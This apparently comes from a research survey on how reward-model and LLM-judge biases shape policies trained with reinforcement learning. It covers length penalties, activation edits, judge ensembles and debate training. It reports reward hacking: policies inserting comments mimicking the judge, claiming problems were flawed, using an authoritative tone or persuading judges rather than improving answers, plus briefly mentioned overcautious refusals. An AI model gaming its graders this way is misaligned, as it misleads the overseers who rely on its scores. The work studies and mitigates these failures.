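A shared grader can make models alike only if its preferences are consistent. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) found an example in short fiction, using 60 pairs of stories. In each pair, one story was by a model trained for extended reasoning and the other was by a counterpart without that training. Seven students of English and psychology chose the story they preferred, while a set of Llama and Qwen judges rated each story separately on qualities such as empathy and narrative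 complexity.

| Comparison | Readers' votes for the reasoning model | Pairs in which the judges rated it higher |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, automatic reasoning effort, and GPT-4o | 60.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort, and GPT-4o | 62.9% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 95.0% |
| All pairs | 55.2% | 98.3% |

The judges rated the reasoning model higher in 59 of the 60 pairs. Two readers chose the same story 51.9 percent of the time, barely more than chance. Individual readers chose the reasoning model's story in 37 to 80 percent of pairs.

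The contrast between 60 and 100 percent doesn't prove that the judges were biased, because the two columns measure different things. If 60 percent of readers preferred GPT-5's story in every pair, a judge that always predicted the majority's choice would pick GPT-5 every time. The DeepSeek comparison is harder to explain this way because readers slightly preferred the other model, but the sample is small enough that their true preference could be close to even.

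Style accounts for some of the judges' preference. They gave higher ratings to stories with shorter sentences, and GPT-5's sentences were 6.5 words shorter on average than GPT-4o's. But DeepSeek's two models wrote sentences of similar length, so the judges must have responded to something else as well. Nobody trained a model on these ratings. If someone did, the reward would favour the same kind of story on nearly every prompt, whereas rewards from different readers would often conflict.

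Using 25 human ratings per response, Jiang and colleagues also found that the scores of reward models and LLM judges correlated less with the average human rating when responses were of similar quality or when people disagreed about them. This is partly a statistical effect, since any grader will correlate less with human ratings that barely vary. But it still matters for GRPO, which magnifies small score differences in groups of nearly equal answers, so a grader's preferences can determine the update even when people have no clear favourite.

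### When sameness costs accuracy

Sameness is often harmless and sometimes desirable. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) sort tasks into eight kinds by what should vary between responses. A question about the largest Spanish-speaking country should get the same answer every time. A mathematics problem also has one answer, but the method of solving it can vary. Responses to a request for a story can also differ in plot and setting.

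In mathematics, a model has fewer strategies to lose on easy problems than on hard ones. Lee and colleagues found several workable approaches for only 0.7 percent of the school problems in GSM8K, compared with 33 percent of the problems in their training set and 49 percent of those in OlympiadBench.

Variety helps when a system generates many solutions and combines them. Suppose one method solves a problem in 40 percent of attempts and another never does. A system that picks one method at random and uses it for all four attempts finds at least one correct solution 44 percent of the time. Trying each method twice raises that to 64 percent, even though the average attempt is no better.

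Lee and colleagues tested this by prompting models to follow particular approaches. They built sets of 16 solutions that differed only in how many approaches they covered, then took the most common final answer in each set.

| Model | One approach | Two approaches | Four approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.1% | 62.9% | 64.9% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 45.0% | 51.4% | 57.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 65.2% | 69.6% | 71.6% |
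| GPT-4o mini, choosing its own approaches | 67.4% | 68.6% | 69.8% |

Covering four approaches instead of one raised accuracy by 6 to 12 percentage points when GPT-5.2 supplied the approaches, but by only 2.4 points when GPT-4o mini generated them itself. Accuracy also rose when a process reward model, rather than a vote, selected the best solution.

An approach helps only if the model can carry it out. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, one to solve each problem in three ways and the other to write up one method in three formats. The first copy was 11.7 points more accurate than the second on problems where the model could carry out the alternative approaches. On 30 problems where it could not, the first copy's advantage was 3.5 points, which could be chance.

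Narrowing had not yet visibly hurt the performance of the policies trained with reinforcement learning. Under plain GRPO, the share of OlympiadBench problems that the smaller model solved within 32 attempts rose from 60.3 to 64.4 percent, even as its coverage of strategies fell. The model's better use of its remaining strategies outweighed whatever it had lost. The results with prompted approaches suggest that it might have solved more problems had it kept the other strategies, but none of the training methods that Lee and colleagues tried preserved them.

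## Can the grader's biases be kept out of the trained model?

A developer who knows that a grader favours long answers can subtract points for length, fix the grader, add more judges, or let a program do part of the grading. Most of these remedies do well in tests of the grader. Researchers have tested far fewer of them by training a model, and some of those have caused new problems.

### What a length penalty did to confidence

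A correction for one bias can push a policy towards another feature that the grader also rewards. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. To test for it, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO on everyday requests. The grader was Skywork-Llama-8B, the reward model that usually scored a plain wrong answer above a hedged correct one. Each answer received

reward = reward model's score − λ × tokens / 100.

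The researchers set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and trained four policies with each value, changing only the random seed. The last three rows of the table come from TriviaQA, a set of factual questions that the policy must answer in its own words.

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
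| Accuracy on open questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Mean stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened the answers, and multiple-choice accuracy stayed about the same. On open questions, however, the policies trained with the larger penalty were wrong far more often and slightly more confident. The policies trained without a penalty stayed close to the original model, so the penalty caused both increases.

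The policy's stated confidence exceeded its accuracy by 24 points without the penalty and by 43 points with λ at 8. The gap grew mostly because accuracy fell by 15 points, while stated confidence rose by only 4.

Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty further discourages hedging, because hedging adds words and the reward model already scores it lower. They didn't test whether the reward model's bias toward confidence caused the change, and a more confident tone wouldn't by itself make a model forget facts. Repeating the experiment with a reward model whose scores don't depend on confidence would help separate the two effects.

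The size of the penalty also matters. Answers could not exceed 256 tokens during training, so there was little growth to correct. With λ at 4, length ended close to where it had started, and the side effects were borderline at most. The clear damage came with λ at 8, when answers fell well below their original length. Even then, the 95 percent interval for accuracy on open questions is wide, from 29 to 52 percent. The experiment covers one policy and one reward model, so it shows that substitution can happen but not how often it does. When Liu, Harrington and colleagues added a length penalty to an LLM judge's scores, answers stayed short with no loss on their medical test, though that test didn't measure stated confidence.

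A second example comes from a study by Miao and colleagues, which Lamparth and colleagues cite. Policies trained with a similar length penalty still got worse late in training, and the remaining problem was overcautious refusals. The evidence for those refusals is a set of examples, with no comparison to policies trained without the penalty.

### Why tests on fixed answers can't certify a fix

Developers usually check a correction on a fixed set of answers. They confirm that the new score no longer tracks length and still ranks good answers above bad ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that such tests can't distinguish a successful correction from substitution, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer.

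A small case adapted from their proof shows why. In this case, the grader's score is the sum of length, confidence and quality, each measured in standard deviations. The three are unrelated in the fixed set. The correction removes length from the score, leaving confidence plus quality, and it works perfectly on the fixed set.

Training, however, acts on the policy's own answers, where the three features may be correlated. By the covariance formula, removing length from the reward changes the average of any other feature by minus its covariance with length, divided by β. If the features are normally distributed and β is 1, four different starting policies give four different outcomes, measured against training with the uncorrected score:

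| Correlation of length with quality | Correlation of length with confidence | Change in quality | Change in confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better answers, with a side effect |
| +0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | +0.5 | Substitution |
| +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | Overcorrection |

The grader, the correction and the fixed set are the same in all four rows, so any test on that set gives the same result for each row. Adding more answers or more kinds of bias to the set doesn't help unless the answers come from the policy.

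A developer could draw the test answers from the starting policy and weight them by exp(r/β), as in the formula for the best policy. This in effect simulates the training run, but it becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting policy rarely writes.

Tests of how a grader ranks answers also miss changes in the spread of its scores, and those changes alter the influence of the drift penalty. GRPO cancels much of the change in spread by dividing by the standard deviation, but methods that use the raw scores don't.

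Fixed tests are still useful for weeding out bad graders. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues with ten reward models of varying quality. A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test had a correlation of 0.61 with the performance of the policy trained with that reward model, as judged by the other reward models. That correlation is too weak to confirm that a particular correction worked.

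### Thirty published corrections

To show that a correction works, a study would have to find that the policy's true quality rose and that no other unwanted feature changed. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for reducing bias in reward models and preference training, and none of the studies behind them reported both results. Five methods lowered quality in at least one setting, two of them only in the reviewers' own tests. For another 12, the studies reported better answers but didn't measure side effects across a stated list of features. For the other 13, the studies didn't isolate the correction's effect on a policy. None of the studies measured the resulting policy's stated confidence.

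This standard is demanding, and a method that works can fail it because of incomplete reporting. The review therefore shows that the evidence is limited, not that 30 methods failed.

ODIN, one of the better-tested methods, trains a reward model with two outputs. One captures the effect of length, and the other, which is meant to capture quality, supplies the reward. Policies trained with ODIN outscored ordinary ones at the same answer length. When another group rebuilt the method on different data, their policy did no better than one trained without the correction, though that comparison didn't match answers by length.

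### Repairing the grader

Fein and colleagues edit the reward model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading an answer. To find the direction associated with length, they feed it concise and verbose versions of the same correct answers, average the activations for each kind, and subtract one average from the other. Scaling the difference to length 1 gives a direction p. They then replace each activation h with

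h − (p · h) p,

which removes the part of h that lies along p. No retraining is necessary. In the older reward model that favoured verbosity, the correlation between score and length on RewardBench 2 fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Averaged over five reward models, accuracy on that test fell only from 70.1 to 69.3 percent.

The edit works less well when a bias overlaps with useful information. Fein and colleagues could not lower the reward models' scores for a user's wrong suggestions without also lowering their scores for correct ones or causing other losses. The best strength for the edit also varies by model. When the edit targeted stated confidence, full strength raised the correlation between confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in one Skywork model. In AllenAI-Llama-8B, full strength cut the correlation from 0.27 to 0.10, while half strength raised it to 0.33.

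Lamparth and colleagues compared this edit with a simpler correction by Huang and colleagues, which fits a curve of score against length across all prompts and subtracts it from the scores. For each prompt, a small Llama model wrote 64 answers, and the reward model picked the one it scored highest. The correlations below are between score and length, ignoring sign, and every figure is an average over five reward models.

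| | No correction | Curve subtracted | Activations edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation within a prompt, everyday requests | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Correlation within a prompt, school mathematics | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Accuracy of the chosen answer, school mathematics | 62.1% | 61.2% | 62.8% |

Subtracting the curve cut the correlation with length from 0.32 to 0.04 across all everyday requests together. But answers are compared only with others to the same prompt, and within prompts the dependence on length grew slightly. GRPO also compares answers only within a prompt, so a correction fitted across prompts could fail in the same way during training.

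The edit did better, but with one of the five reward models it still lowered the quality of the answers chosen for everyday requests. Fein and Lamparth worked on both papers, so this isn't an independent comparison. Choosing among 64 finished answers also doesn't change the weights of the model that wrote them, and neither paper trained a policy with an edited reward model.

LLM judges need a different method for removing bias, because developers often can't access their activations. Zhou, Huang and colleagues retrain judges on pairs in which the worse answer has an appealing but irrelevant feature, such as an assertive tone or an impressive citation. They use reinforcement learning for judges that write a verdict. For reward models, they use contrastive learning, which teaches a model to separate good examples from bad ones. They report that this reduces the biases while largely preserving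 the judges' general ability.

Those results concern the judges' verdicts. The design could also overcorrect. If an assertive tone appears mainly in the worse answers, a judge can learn to penalize assertiveness itself, as some newer reward models learned to penalize length. Including pairs in which the better answer is assertive should reduce that risk.

Leng and colleagues' corrected reward model for stated confidence is one of the few fixes with direct evidence of a benefit in a trained policy.

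### Combining several judges

If two judges have different biases, averaging their scores should weaken both biases. Liu, Harrington and colleagues tested this in training, using the same small Qwen policy and medical rubrics as their comparison of single judges. They also tried two refinements.

The first refinement drops rollouts on which the two judges' ratings differ by more than 30 percent of the scale. The program replaces the reward of each such rollout with the average reward of the remaining rollouts in its group, so its advantage is zero and it doesn't affect the update. The second refinement gives more weight to the judge whose rating is less uncertain. A judge's weight is 1/(1 + v), where v is the variance of its probability distribution over the possible ratings.

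| Training judges | How the scores were combined | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | – | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | – | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o mini | – | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | Plain average | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | Average, disagreements dropped | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini | Average, disagreements dropped | 0.295 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini | Weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
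| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini | Weighted, disagreements dropped | 0.364 |

The plain average of Gemini and DeepSeek fell between the two judges and below the best individual judge. Dropping about 5 percent of the rollouts made this pair better than every individual judge. For the other pair, the same rule worked only when combined with the confidence weights.

The gains are less certain than the table suggests. On a sample of 1,000 questions, policies trained with Gemini and DeepSeek as judges scored 0.314 with nothing dropped, 0.273 with 2 percent of rollouts dropped, 0.330 with 5 percent and 0.301 with 9 percent. There is no obvious reason dropping 2 percent should hurt so much when dropping 5 percent helps, so differences between training runs may explain much of the pattern. The researchers also chose the 30 percent threshold using questions from the final medical test. In science, where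 they trained each policy five times, the best pair of judges led to a score of 0.412, compared with 0.406 for the best single judge, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Averaging judges' scores doesn't remove the biases they share. Suppose two judges each add 0.10 points for a long answer, and only one of them adds 0.10 for a closing summary. Their average still adds 0.10 for length and 0.05 for the summary. Dropping answers on which the judges differ by more than 0.30 wouldn't help either, because they reward length equally and differ by only 0.10 over summaries. That rule catches large conflicts over individual answers, but a stylistic bias can shape the trained model through small differences repeated thousands of times.

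The training results fit this. The policy wrote much longer answers when trained with either Gemini or DeepSeek alone as the judge. When both judges were used, training with LoRA, which limits how far a model can change, gave substantially shorter answers than full training, so using two judges was not enough to control length. Liu, Harrington and colleagues acknowledge that shared biases remain. They also warn that the rule could discard an answer because one judge flagged a safety problem and the other did not.

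### Judges that reason before scoring

A judge that works through an answer before scoring it might rely less on surface features. In the experiment by Liu, Yu and colleagues, a stronger reference judge gave high scores to a policy trained under a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, but not to one trained under a 14-billion-parameter judge that scored answers directly. But the policies trained under reasoning judges got part of their high scores by learning to persuade the reference judge instead of giving better answers, and the persuasion also worked on other LLM judges.

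Reasoning alone was not enough for the small judges to produce strong policies. They also had to learn from the reference judge's written reasoning, as well as its scores. Giving the direct-scoring judges rubrics written by the reference judge did not work either. Longer reasoning by the judge led to higher scores from the reference judge, but persuasion also raised those scores, so the increase isn't clear evidence of better answers.

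The experiment also doesn't show that reasoning removes stylistic preferences. In Soumik's tests, some judges favoured padding more when asked to analyse two answers step by step. And the method takes a lot of compute. By default, Liu, Yu and colleagues used as many machines to run the reasoning judge as to train the policy.

### Adding a critic

Debate training gives the judge help rather than making it stronger. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers at Google DeepMind trained one Gemini model both to solve competition mathematics problems, as the solver, and to argue that the solutions were wrong, as the critic. A weaker Gemini model read the solution and the criticism, then voted on whether the final answer was correct. If the solver received a reward of r, the critic received 1 − r. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

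In the baseline, the same judge graded a single policy with no critic. The reward kept rising, but accuracy peaked and then fell. The policy wrote in an authoritative tone, claimed that problems were flawed and inserted comments made to look like the judge's own. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, accuracy reached a slightly higher peak and stayed near it.

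| Training | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers checked by a program | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45 percent of the gap between the judge and the program (2.1 of 4.7 points). The stability matters more than this gain, because a developer without correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training there. Some of the stability may come from slower training, since the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and spent only about half of each batch on the solver.

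The critic also developed bad habits. It found some real gaps in solutions, but it quibbled over the wording of problems and, late in training, rarely admitted that a solution was right. Instructing it to confirm correct solutions made no difference, because the reward favoured attacking them. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes critiques full of bold type and capital letters, demanding that the judge reject a solution over a supposedly catastrophic flaw.

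In early experiments without a word limit, the critic exploited the judge's preference for long text and won almost every debate, and accuracy collapsed. The successful runs limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words. The limit worked, but it left less room to explain a subtle error. It also corrects only for length bias, and the critic's emphatic formatting may be another case of one exploit replacing another.

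Developers would discard the critic after training and keep only the solver's first answer, so the critic's shouting doesn't have to reach users. In debate, that answer no longer showed the baseline's more blatant tricks, though the solver still took shortcuts and sometimes called a problem flawed. Because both roles share the same weights and a model's habits can spread between settings, the solver's style still needs a separate check.

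Other changes to the grading were less successful. Showing the judge two solutions side by side led to faster reward hacking than the baseline. Asking for numbered steps gave a lower peak and a rapid decline. Preliminary runs with a critic that didn't learn alongside the solver did no better than the baseline, which suggests the critic has to adapt as the solver finds new ways to exploit the grading.

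When the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning and limiting its response to 50 words, adding a third turn in which the solver answered the critique kept the judge more accurate than a critique alone, even though both sides used bluster. All these results concern math problems with a definite final answer, where a critic can point to a specific mistake. It is still unknown whether debate would help a judge compare two valid proofs or two ways of explaining a method.

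### Letting a program check what it can

When a program checks a criterion such as a word limit, the judge's stylistic preferences can't affect the score for that criterion. Suppose an answer fails five rubric items worth 0.1 points each, and claiming to comply raises the judge's chance of wrongly accepting each item by 20 percentage points. The claim then adds 0.1 points to the score on average. If a program checks three of the five items, the claim adds only 0.04.

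The evidence from trained policies is encouraging but doesn't isolate the effect of letting the grader run programs. Liu and Wang trained one policy under ReVeR, which can run short programs, and another under Rubric-RM, which judges by reading alone. Both policies seldom said their own work was correct.

Programs can also reward a style by accident, as the keyword checks of Egashira and colleagues did, and even a correct checker doesn't preserve a variety of strategies. Using a program can remove a judge's influence over a criterion, but the program won't reward sound or varied reasoning unless someone has written that into the reward.

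Shuffling the order of answers limits the effect of a known weakness in the grader, and so does using step scores only where every rollout fails. Neither makes the grader better at judging reasoning.

### Checking the trained policy

Tests of the grader can't guarantee a good result, so developers have to examine the policy itself. Lamparth and colleagues recommend trying a corrected reward model on at least two different starting policies, either in a short training run or by using it to choose the best of many answers. They recommend tracking at least correctness, length, confidence and agreement with the user's mistakes. A clean result rules out substitution only among the tracked features.

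The list would need to be longer for reasoning style. A program can count hedges, closing claims of compliance, steps and abandoned attempts, and compare the counts with those of a policy trained without the correction. Counting the strategies in an answer requires a judge or a human expert. Comparing answers from early and late in training, as the log-reading agent did in the CHERRL experiments, also helps find habits that nobody thought to list.

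Held-out judges provide a broader check, but they are not fully independent if they use the training rubric. The three leading models that Mahmoud and colleagues used as judges preferred the trained policy only when given this rubric, which carried its bias into the test. For the same reason, Lamparth and colleagues advise against testing with a judge that shares the reward's specification.

A held-out judge can also share the training judge's preferences without sharing its instructions, as Arena-Hard's judge may have done with self-praise. Using judges from several model families reduces this risk, but only as far as their preferences differ. A firmer check is to mix tasks with known answers into the training prompts, withhold the answers from the grader, and track whether its verdicts stay correct. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* tracked its judge this way and found that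 the judge agreed with the correct answers less often as the baseline policy learned to exploit it. This check can't detect a change in style that leaves the final answers unchanged.

A held-out judge also loses some independence when developers use it to choose a setting or decide when to stop training. If they save 20 versions of a policy and keep the one that the judge scores highest, they are selecting for whatever that judge favours, though much more weakly than training does. Liu, Harrington and colleagues chose their medical threshold using scores from GPT-4o mini, which was also one of the judges in their best pair. They then had GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another family, grade the saved answers, and the pair still came first.
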